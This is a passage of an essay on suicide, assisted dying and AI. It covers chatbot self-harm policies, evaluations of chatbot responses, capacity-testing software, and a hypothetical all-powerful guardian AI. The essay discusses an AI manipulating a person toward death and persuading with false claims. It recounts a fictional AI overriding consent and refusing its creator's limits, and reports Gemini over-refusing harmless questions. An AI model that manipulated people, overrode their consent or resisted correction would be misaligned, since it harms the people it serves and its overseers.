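OpenAI had promised to do roughly that less than a week after the Carlson interview, when Altman announced that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, would contact the authorities. If the Habibs are right, the promise did not help Mathias more than six months later. To keep it, OpenAI has to know that a user is a minor, recognize the danger and have some way to reach a parent.

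OpenAI publishes the general rules for ChatGPT's behavior in a document called the Model Spec. Under the versions published in 2025, ChatGPT must not encourage or enable self-harm. It may talk about suicide but should not give details of methods. When a user is suicidal, it should respond with sympathy, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources. If the danger seems immediate, it should urge them to contact emergency services. It should not assume that everyone who mentions suicide is in a crisis.

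For adults, OpenAI's intervention stops at advice. In August 2025 the company said that it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, though it might refer threats against others. Its lawyers have since opposed a legal duty to report even those threats. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that they told a federal court in November that the company should not have to meet the standard for psychotherapists, who must warn the authorities about a patient's credible violent threats.

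Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants its chatbot, Claude, to have, and relies more on judgment than on fixed rules. It says Claude should care about a user's long-term wellbeing and respect their right to make decisions about their own life. If a person wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favor their autonomy. But when someone's life is at risk, Claude must always point them to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if a business that built a product on Claude has told it to stick to other subjects.

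The guidance on autonomy clearly covers someone who wants to climb a dangerous mountain alone. Read literally, it could also cover suicide, which is legal in most countries and may endanger nobody else. The passages on wellbeing and risk to life show that Anthropic doesn't want Claude to read it that way with someone in distress. They don't specify what Claude should say to a calm, informed adult who asks how assisted dying works in Switzerland. Suicide is not on the constitution's short list of things Claude must never help with, so the answer depends on Claude's judgment.

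Both companies' chatbots can only talk, refuse or suggest a phone number, so any call to a parent or the police has to come from the people who run them.

### A million users a week

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. The company cautioned that the true number could be quite different because such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

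Comparing the estimate with Altman's guess of 1,500 deaths shows why calling the authorities is so difficult. Even if all 1,500 people had shown clear signs in the week they died, about 800 people would have shown such signs for each death. For each death, a company that reported everyone would send the police to about 799 homes where nobody was going to die that week. Some of those visits would still help, because a person can be in danger without dying. Others would frighten people or discourage them from confiding in anything. Alerting parents is easier to defend, because a needless call does a parent little harm.

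Chatbots' answers have improved, at least by their makers' own measures. OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT, on more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. It reported that 91% of the answers met its standards, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote those standards itself and used software to grade the answers. It also chose the conversations because they were difficult, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

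Independent research from 2025 was less reassuring. Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation and his colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide, and 13 clinicians rated how risky it would be to answer each one. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini each question 100 times, which produced 9,000 answers. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk questions and never directly answered the highest-risk ones. They were inconsistent on the rest, and both sometimes answered questions that the clinicians considered risky. Gemini often refused even harmless questions, such as requests for statistics. Its refusals probably prevented some bad answers, but they would also have turned away people with good reasons to ask, such as a student or a bereaved father.

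Single questions are an easy test, because people in trouble usually talk for longer. In another 2025 study, led by Wojciech Pichowicz, researchers tested 29 chatbots, including many sold for mental health, by playing a user whose suicidal thoughts got worse as the conversation went on. None responded adequately by the study's original criteria, and 14 failed even a relaxed version. The chatbots often didn't give the right emergency number for the user's country. OpenAI has admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, the kind the families describe.

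All these tests used models that their makers have since replaced. The suits are also partly about an old model. According to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, the cases the court first joined arose from GPT-4o, which came before GPT-5. Newer models may do much better, but Mathias Habib died in 2026, after OpenAI's announced improvements.

### Software that judges capacity

Philip Nitschke, an Australian former doctor who campaigns for the right to die, wants software to decide whether a person has the mental capacity to choose to end their life. He thinks adults of sound mind should not need a doctor's permission. Under his plan, a person would take an online test with an animated interviewer, and anyone who passed could end their life within the next 24 hours. The software was not ready when his organization's first client used its service in Switzerland in 2024, so she had an ordinary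 psychiatric assessment. No published trial seems to have compared the software with experienced human assessors.

Switzerland is an obvious place to try this, because its criminal law requires the person to have capacity but doesn't specify who must assess it. In Oregon and Canada, software could at most advise the two practitioners the law requires.

Nitschke's best argument is that psychiatrists disagree, as they did about C and some of the Dutch psychiatric patients, while software would at least apply the same test to everyone. But the software's makers have to decide which past assessments were correct. If they had trained it on assessments by the psychiatrist whose standard the judge in C's case considered too high, it would have applied that standard to everyone.

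An online test also misses much of what an assessor looks for. A doctor can send a relative out of the room, read the medical records, or notice that a patient is drunk, but the test can't detect a relative sitting next to the webcam and supplying the answers. Psychiatrists also listen for hesitation and return to a worrying remark a week later, which a test taken in an afternoon doesn't allow.

A test that is easy to take also attracts different people, which affects how often its approvals are wrong. Suppose that software judges capacity correctly 95% of the time, and that 1,000 patients take the test after several appointments with doctors, so only 100 of them lack capacity. It would pass 855 people who have capacity and 5 who don't. If instead 1,000 people find the test online at night, and 900 of them are too distressed or ill to decide, it would pass 95 who have capacity and 45 who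 don't. Nearly a third of those it approved should have failed. People could also retake the test, and if each attempt gave someone without capacity an independent 5% chance of passing, they would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

These numbers are invented, and treating the attempts as independent is unrealistic, because someone who fails once will probably fail again for the same reason. But they show that the results depend heavily on who takes the test. The appointments that assisted-dying laws require already screen out many people in a temporary crisis, whereas the 24-hour limit would give someone who has passed the test a reason to hurry.

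A more modest use of software seems reasonable. It could compare what a patient said in January with what she said in June, or flag signs of depression her doctor might have missed, and leave the decision to people who have met her. One remaining risk is that a tired doctor would simply agree with the software.

### What a chatbot doesn't know

If the applicant typed her request into ChatGPT today, it couldn't distinguish her from the other million people who show signs of suicidal planning that week. A teenager pretending to be a dying woman in Oregon could send exactly the same words as a real one, and ChatGPT couldn't check the user's age or health, or whether she had wanted to die for ten years or a few hours.

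Anthropic's constitution addresses this problem by asking Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the reply that would be best for all of them together. For most messages about wanting to die, that reply will be cautious. A calm adult who gets a hotline number she doesn't need is annoyed and looks elsewhere, but the wrong answer could lead to a 15-year-old boy's death. This is a good reason for a strict default, even for someone who doesn't think suicide is always wrong. The reason becomes weaker as an AI learns more about the person it is talking to, because it depends on the AI not knowing who that person is.

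Chatbots also can't do much about the reasons people want to die. ChatGPT can suggest that a lonely man join a choir, and may help him write to one, but it can't cure his depression, pay his rent or sit with him through the night. It may be the only thing he talks to, as the Raines say happened with their son.

A chatbot's refusal also doesn't stop adults from seeking help to die elsewhere. The woman in Oregon can call her doctor, who may write the prescription, and a German can go to one of the right-to-die associations. Neither needs OpenAI's permission to die, whereas the applicant would need the guardian's permission.

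## What a guardian able to prevent every death should do

A doctor's refusal of assisted dying is rarely final. The patient can ask another doctor, and her illness may kill her while she looks for one. If the guardian refuses a request, the applicant stays alive for as long as it keeps refusing.

### How a guardian differs from a doctor

When a doctor does nothing and the patient dies, most people blame the disease, and the US Supreme Court relied on this reasoning in *Vacco*. The guardian can't make the same argument, because it can cure every disease and prevent any death. If the applicant dies, it will be because the guardian decided not to stop her.

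A guardian that lets a woman die when she wants to doesn't kill her, but it does play a part in her death. A parliament that allows mountaineering is in a similar position. It could save lives every year with a ban, and though nobody says it kills the climbers who fall, it has still made a decision. It can defend that decision by saying that the climbers' lives are theirs to risk, and the guardian could give the same reason for letting the woman die. If the guardian refuses to let her die, it needs a reason for that too, because keeping her alive is also something it does.

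Doctors are allowed to refuse to help someone die partly because the person can ask another doctor. Ernst Haas could write to 170 psychiatrists, but the applicant has only one guardian to ask, so its refusal to stand aside amounts to a ban.

Adding more guardians would help only if they reasoned differently. Dutch law requires an independent second doctor because two people are less likely to make the same mistake, but a copy of the guardian would probably repeat the original's. A guardian that misunderstood grief would misjudge every grieving person alive, while a doctor with the same misunderstanding might misjudge a few dozen patients in a career. But if the guardians judged independently, an applicant could ask each in turn until one approved. With ten guardians, each with a 10% chance of wrongly approving someone in a passing crisis, the chance that at least one would approve is 1 −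 0.9^10, or about 65%.

The guardian also helps create the wish it has to judge. A doctor usually meets a patient who already wants to die, but the guardian has been arranging the applicant's world for years. It has removed the dangers, does most of the useful work better than she could, and influences what she hears about. If she feels nobody needs her, the guardian may be part of the reason.

A doctor who suspected that a drug she had prescribed was making a patient suicidal would stop the drug before assessing the patient's wish to die. Similarly, the guardian could offer to withdraw from part of the applicant's life for a few years, leaving her and her neighbors to do work that matters to them. If her wish to die faded, the guardian would have evidence that its involvement had contributed to the wish, which it could not have gotten from an interview. Because the guardian would be judging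 the effects of its own conduct, there is good reason for someone else to check its conclusion.

### A machine that lets nobody die

In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel written in 1994, Roger Williams imagines a guardian that never lets anyone die. A scientist called Lawrence builds Prime Intellect, a computer that must obey the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human or, "through inaction", to allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First.

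A machine could satisfy a simple rule against harming people by doing nothing. The clause about inaction makes it responsible for every harm that it could prevent. This requires little of a computer that can only talk, but Prime Intellect discovers how to control matter at a distance. It soon scans a nearby hospital and finds Caroline Hubert, a 106-year-old cancer patient whose heart has stopped after an overdose of morphine. It restarts her heart, removes the morphine molecule by molecule and then removes her tumors. Nobody asks her whether she wants this. Removing the morphine also brings back her pain, which the machine doesn't yet know about.

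Lawrence tries to make Prime Intellect ask permission. It accepts a rule against altering a person without consent, but that rule ranks below the one against causing death. When he then tries to forbid it to use technology on anyone's surroundings without permission, it refuses because the ban conflicts with what the First Law already requires.

Later in the novel, Lawrence explains how Prime Intellect decides whether to act. It divides the harm of acting by the harm of not acting, and it must act whenever the result is below one. Suppose overriding the applicant's wish counts as a harm of 5 and her death as a harm of 100. The result is 0.05, so the machine saves her. It would still save her if she doubled or tripled the first number by explaining how much she hates being alive. Ordering it to let her die would not change the outcome, because orders fall under the Second Law, which yields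 to the First.

Prime Intellect refuses to let anyone die because it treats death as worse than anything else that can happen to a person. The inaction clause alone doesn't require this. If Lawrence had counted centuries of unwanted life as a serious harm, the same clause might have obliged Prime Intellect to let some people die.

In the novel, people look for substitutes. Some become "Death Jockeys", who arrange violent deaths for themselves under a contract that keeps Prime Intellect from intervening until the last moment, when it restores them. If a Death Jockey changes her mind and begs to be rescued, the ratio for rescuing her is about 1.06, so Prime Intellect narrowly decides not to intervene. A rule that forbids all death thus permits torture, because the victim survives it. Other people have the machine stimulate the pleasure centers of their brains and never do anything else.

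After nearly 600 years, Caroline argues that these people, lost in pleasure, are no longer human and are therefore as good as dead. She says everyone will end up like them given endless time, so Prime Intellect will have caused more deaths than it prevented. As she talks, the ratio for undoing its world falls from 4.6 to 1.12. It drops below one after Lawrence agrees with her and asks for the pleasure treatment himself, and the machine's world collapses.

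Caroline is right that a small yearly risk eventually becomes a near certainty if nobody ever comes back. But a guardian that let people die would also eventually lose everyone if they died at any steady rate, so her argument doesn't show that permitting death would keep more people in the world. It does suggest that a guardian can't keep people engaged with life merely by preventing death.

In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams blames Lawrence's design. The machine has no ethical system, only rules about immediate human desires. Williams thinks this might be adequate for a computer that only holds conversations, but not for one with godlike power. He also doubts that even a machine that powerful could avoid all mistakes, and points out that the consequences of a mistake grow with the machine's power.

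### Death by default in the Culture

In *A few notes on The Culture* (1994), the novelist Iain M. Banks describes a far more relaxed arrangement. The Culture, the setting of many of his novels, is a civilization of thirty trillion people who share it with superintelligent AIs called Minds. Its people reach the equivalent of their mid-twenties, age very slowly for about three centuries, then age faster and die at 350 to 400.

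The Culture could prevent these deaths, and some of its people choose biological immortality. Most keep the lifespan they were born with, so they don't have to pick a date or apply to anyone. They can accept mortality without choosing death, which is the compromise Fileva described and the applicant has lost. At 240, she would still have to wait more than a century for a natural death in the Culture. But Banks writes that "nothing in the Culture is compulsory", which suggests that no Mind would make her wait.

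The machines do prevent murder. Someone who has killed gets a "slap-drone", a robot that follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he never kills again. This roughly enforces Mill's distinction between harming others and harming oneself.

Iain M. Banks's fictional Culture has no laws, but it does have manners. Pretending that death isn't natural is considered "bad manners", and people with bad manners may find that nobody talks to them or invites them to parties. A woman who chose immortality might get fewer invitations after her 400th birthday. Velleman feared that a right to die would force people to justify staying alive. In the Culture, anyone who outlived the usual age could face that burden, even though everyone was free to do so. A guardian that adopted a default lifespan would therefore have to consider what the default implied about people who declined it.

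Banks also describes how freedom can reveal that something is wrong with a society. If everyone were free to spend most of their time drugged, and did so, its members would know they had to make reality more appealing. Chosen deaths could provide the same warning. The guardian might already know how unhappy people were, but the people who had to judge it would not, and it would struggle to explain away a sudden rise in chosen deaths.

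*Review of Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (2014) divides fiction about deathless humanity into two schools. Greg Egan's is hopeful and imagines whole societies that find meaning without death, while Roger Williams's is bleak. Neither is evidence of how real people would feel, because the author decides how the characters feel, so Caroline's misery is no better as evidence than the Culture's contentment. Fiction is more useful for testing a rule. A reader can trace how the First Law leads to a hospital room where nobody consults the patient, and it would lead there even if Williams had given everyone a happy ending.

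### Five policies

The guardian could follow any of at least five policies. Here is what each would mean for a teenager in crisis, the depressed man of 40 who refuses treatment, and the applicant.

| Policy | Teenager in a crisis | Depressed man of 40 | The applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid every chosen death | Lives | Lives | Lives against her will |
| Never interfere | May die tonight | May die | May die if she can find the means |
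| Permit after tests and a wait | Lives through the crisis | May die if he has capacity and his wish lasts | May die |
| Permit when every remedy the person accepts has failed | May die if she accepts no remedy | May die, since he accepts none | May die after trying those she accepts |
| Leave the decision to a human body | Lives at least until the body decides | Uncertain | Uncertain |

The case for forbidding every chosen death is that death is irreversible, whereas the guardian can later reverse a wrongful refusal. Nobody would die because of a temporary crisis or pressure from family. But today's bans on assisted dying only withhold help from people who will die anyway. The guardian's ban would keep someone alive against their will for centuries, which no law has been able to do.

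George Dvorsky, who supports radical life extension, argues in io9's *Why You Should Fight For Your Right to Die* that longer lives make the right to die more important, because both life extension and assisted suicide are matters of control over one's own body. He objects that without this right, a person who no longer wanted to live after 500 years would have to live indefinitely.

Dvorsky lists a terminal illness and intolerable pain among the conditions for help to die today, and the person of 500 in his future case has neither. That case therefore rests on another principle he defends, that the law must respect competent choices that don't harm others. Someone could support assisted death under today's conditions and still reject it for the person of 500. A mistaken death also takes more from someone who would have lived longer, so a longer life doesn't by itself strengthen the case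 for a right to die. His argument is most persuasive against a permanent ban, which would keep the applicant alive for 1,400 years whatever the guardian learned about her in that time.

Under a ban on dying, a guardian that has to care about people's welfare also has a motive to make unhappy people happy by altering their minds without their consent. In *Three Worlds Collide*, a story by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, aliens who can't tolerate suffering want to remove it from humanity, and in one ending some people kill themselves rather than be changed.

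Some people who discuss AI online fear this fate more than extinction. They reason that everyone has to die anyway, but an AI that had learned the human taboo against suicide might never let them die, and might also change their values. One reply is that the taboo is seldom absolute. Many people would make an exception for someone whose situation is bad enough or whose wish is clearly settled, so they probably wouldn't deliberately give an AI the harshest version of the taboo. This is reassuring only if somebody chooses the AI's values carefully, which Lawrence failed to do.

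Another reply is that having one's values rewritten is much like dying, so a person who isn't afraid of death shouldn't be afraid of that either. But she may reasonably mind what happens to her body and her name after she is gone. Also, if rewriting the applicant's values would be equivalent to killing her, a guardian that forbids every death must not rewrite them. Caroline defeats Prime Intellect with an argument of this kind.

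A guardian that never interfered would have no power over chosen deaths to abuse, and applicants wouldn't have to prove anything to it. But it would also let people in a crisis die, though most of them don't go on to kill themselves if someone stops them. It would hardly be a guardian if it let a teenager kill herself when it could easily stop her.

The rule "never interfere" is also unclear for an AI that has designed everyone's surroundings. If it has removed every dangerous object, people can't die even when it leaves them alone. If it puts the means of suicide on every street corner, more people will use them, as the experience with bridge barriers suggests. The guardian has to decide how dangerous to make the world, and its choice will affect who dies.

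Permitting death after tests and a wait has the advantage of treating the teenager and the applicant differently for a relevant reason. The tests could be the German court's four conditions, which the applicant meets. But the guardian would write and mark the tests, and would also have influenced the person taking them. It could always find one more doubt if it wanted everyone to live, or stop looking if it wanted a smaller population. Publishing the criteria and fixing the length of the wait in advance would make either abuse harder, but an outsider would still have to trust the guardian's account of the applicant's state of mind.

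A guardian could treat death as a last resort, permitting it only after every remedy the person accepts had failed. Many people who want to die would rather have company, work or relief from pain, and the guardian could provide most of these. The policy resembles Canada's clause on acceptable treatment, and it can be too lax or too strict. The depressed man accepts no remedies, so he qualifies immediately. A woman who agrees to try everything might never qualify, because a superintelligence would keep finding new remedies. If it found 10,000 and each took a month, trying them all would take 833 years.

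People would therefore get what they wanted sooner by refusing all help. The guardian could avoid this by asking everyone to give a few promising remedies a fair trial within a fixed period, and then accepting the result. The policy would then be a form of tests and a wait, and probably a better one than making people wait without trying anything.

The remaining policy is to let humans decide, through a court, a committee or a parliament. People can question such a body, appeal its decisions and replace its members, none of which they can easily do with a guardian. The workload need not be a problem, since Dutch euthanasia committees already review more than 10,000 deaths a year.

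But the committee's members would depend on the guardian for most of what they knew about the applicant, and it could influence them as easily as it influences her. They would also be worse than the guardian at recognizing depression. Some might have an interest in the outcome. In a city where a child can be born only after someone has died, for example, a member who hopes to become a parent gains a little whenever the committee approves an application.

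A human institution might do better at setting the rules and hearing appeals than at examining every applicant. The guardian would still supply the evidence, but the institution would decide what that evidence had to show. If no human institution set the rules, the guardian would have to choose among these policies itself, and people who disliked its choice could do nothing about it.

### Talking her out of it, or into it

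Whichever policy it follows, the guardian will probably talk to the applicant about her decision. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how much influence such conversations can have. They ran four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations, most of them about British political and social issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI or a person.

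The AI moved participants 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a conversation about something else, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

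The average shift was about 13 points, and an opinion about policy is probably easier to change than a wish that has lasted ten years, so these results don't show that an AI could talk almost anyone out of dying. But the researchers used commercial chatbots that had no previous contact with the participants. The guardian would be far more capable and would have had years of contact with the applicant.

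A guardian might also talk people into dying. If its goal was to maximize total happiness, it could conclude that creating a new happy person is easier than helping an old unhappy one. Without threatening or lying, it could dwell on her losses, praise people who had chosen to die, and let her think that the decision was her own.

The AI's advantage in Hackenburg and colleagues' study seems to come from making more factual claims. It made about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. A rule could therefore limit the guardian to human speed and length. This would help less against a superintelligence, which could persuade people with a few well-chosen words.

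The applicant couldn't rely on noticing the guardian's lies. Study participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones. Someone else would have to check what the guardian told her, and human reviewers could do that only for facts they could verify independently.

Waiting offers better protection. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A waiting period could therefore let persuasion fade as well as show whether a wish lasts. If the guardian didn't mention the subject for a year, most of the influence of a single conversation would probably wear off, whichever way it had pushed her, but the influence might never wear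 off if the guardian raised the subject every morning.

If the guardian knows that her estranged son wants to see her, it would also be wrong to withhold this for the sake of neutrality. As a reasonable compromise, it could tell her everything relevant once, including the best case on each side, with a person she trusts in the room. It would then not raise the subject again unless she asked or something important changed. At the end of the year, someone else could ask her what she wanted.

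### What she would want if she knew more

The guardian might know the applicant well enough to predict what she would decide after hearing every argument. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that predictions of this kind should guide a superintelligence. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box B Fred's "volition" because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating his volition means working out what he would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wished to be.

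Suppose the applicant wants to die because she believes that her son hates her. If he doesn't, her wish rests on a false belief, and the guardian can tell her so. Extrapolation becomes controversial only if she has heard all the facts and still disagrees with what the guardian predicts she would want.

Fred can open box A, find it empty and wish he had listened, which shows that the prediction was right. An applicant who dies can't later regret her choice, so the guardian would have only its prediction that a wiser version of her would have chosen to live, and nobody could ever check it.

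Yudkowsky lists three things that make such predictions less reliable, including distance and spread. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. The applicant might easily understand that she would be glad to see her son, but she might find it incomprehensible that after a thousand years of mental enhancement she would live for a kind of mathematics that doesn't exist yet. Spread is high when she wants to live in some of her possible futures and to die in others.

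The third is muddle, which Yudkowsky illustrates with someone who wants a banana only as long as he can't have one. The eight Belgian patients who chose to live once they had permission to die were in a similar position. If the guardian predicted that the applicant would do the same, refusing her or hurrying her would be a mistake. The best response would be to give her permission and let her leave it unused.

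Yudkowsky thinks that "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" settles the matter between humans, because people are bad at extrapolating what others want and too fond of interfering for someone else's good. MacDonald took a similar view in C's case. But Yudkowsky doesn't apply this rule to a superintelligence, which he compares to a genie. If a genie explained that a wish was dangerous and then granted it because the person insisted, Yudkowsky would see little moral difference between that and shooting the person. He wants an AI to be slow to say yes, and to listen when a person's future selves would shout "Wait! Stop!"

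This seems to count against the applicant, since death is the most final wish she could make, but she understands death about as well as anyone does. The Fred who makes the dangerous wish is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and can't foresee what he is asking for. Yudkowsky also trusts distant predictions much less when they recommend a positive plan than when they warn against something. Keeping her alive for centuries, for reasons she can't recognize as her own, looks like a positive plan. She is also saying "Stop!" herself, so the guardian doesn't need to extrapolate anything to hear it.

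A warning from her future selves is therefore a good reason for the guardian to delay, but a weaker reason to refuse her permanently, unless the guardian can say what she would regret losing and she comes to see its point.

Yudkowsky's proposal also wasn't meant to settle individual requests. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, describes an AI that does what most existing people would want if they knew what it knew and could consider all the arguments. That might produce a general rule about requests to die, but only if most people would agree on one. LessWrong's *coherent extrapolated volition* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, the AI should keep the options open and not decide for them.

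It isn't obvious how a guardian could preserve all of the applicant's options, since letting her die would end every other option and never letting her die would rule out death. It would need a way to release her from life that she could still reverse.

### Suspension instead of death

The guardian might be able to offer long suspension, a dreamless sleep from which it could wake her unharmed. People in the Culture have this option, which they call Storage. Some ask to wake when times become more interesting, others once a century, and others at intervals that keep growing, for example by doubling each time.

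Suppose the applicant slept for one year, woke for a day, slept for two years, woke for another day, and kept doubling the interval. Over 1,400 years she would be awake for ten days, compared with about half a million if the guardian refused her request. On each of those days she could return to life, go back to sleep or ask again to die. While asleep, she would experience no more than if she were dead, and the guardian could still undo a mistake.

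Suspension would be especially valuable to psychiatric patients with illnesses that even the guardian can't yet cure. If they could sleep until a cure arrived, making them wait for it would no longer be cruel.

A long sleep would help the applicant less than it would help someone waiting for a cure, because she has no illness. A waiting period tests a wish because people change while they wait, but she wouldn't change while asleep. She would wake after a century with the same wish and far fewer friends who remembered her. The guardian would learn whether the new world appealed to her, but it couldn't count the time she had slept as evidence that her wish was lasting.

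She would also have to trust the guardian for as long as she slept. It might wake her too early or change her before she woke, and while asleep she could do nothing to prevent either. She could reduce the first risk by setting the conditions for her waking in advance. If she asked it never to wake her, suspension would differ from death only because the guardian could wake her anyway.

Cryonics already preserves people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that doctors will one day revive them, which nobody has yet managed. Dvorsky expects some people with brain diseases to seek assisted suicide in order to live longer, since there is little point in preserving a brain that the disease has already destroyed. The applicant does not want to live longer, so an offer of more life later may not interest her.

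Williams suggests gradual forgetting or a periodic reset as another substitute for death, since either would make room for new growth. He expects people to find it unpleasant. The applicant could object that it would give the rest of her life to somebody else instead of ending it.

The guardian should still offer her suspension, because she might accept it and a mistake would do less harm. But if the guardian allowed only suspension, it would let her be absent without letting her die. She might want her life to be over so that her family could mourn her and stop waiting. People often want a marriage to end for a similar reason, and few would be satisfied with an indefinite separation that their spouse could cancel.
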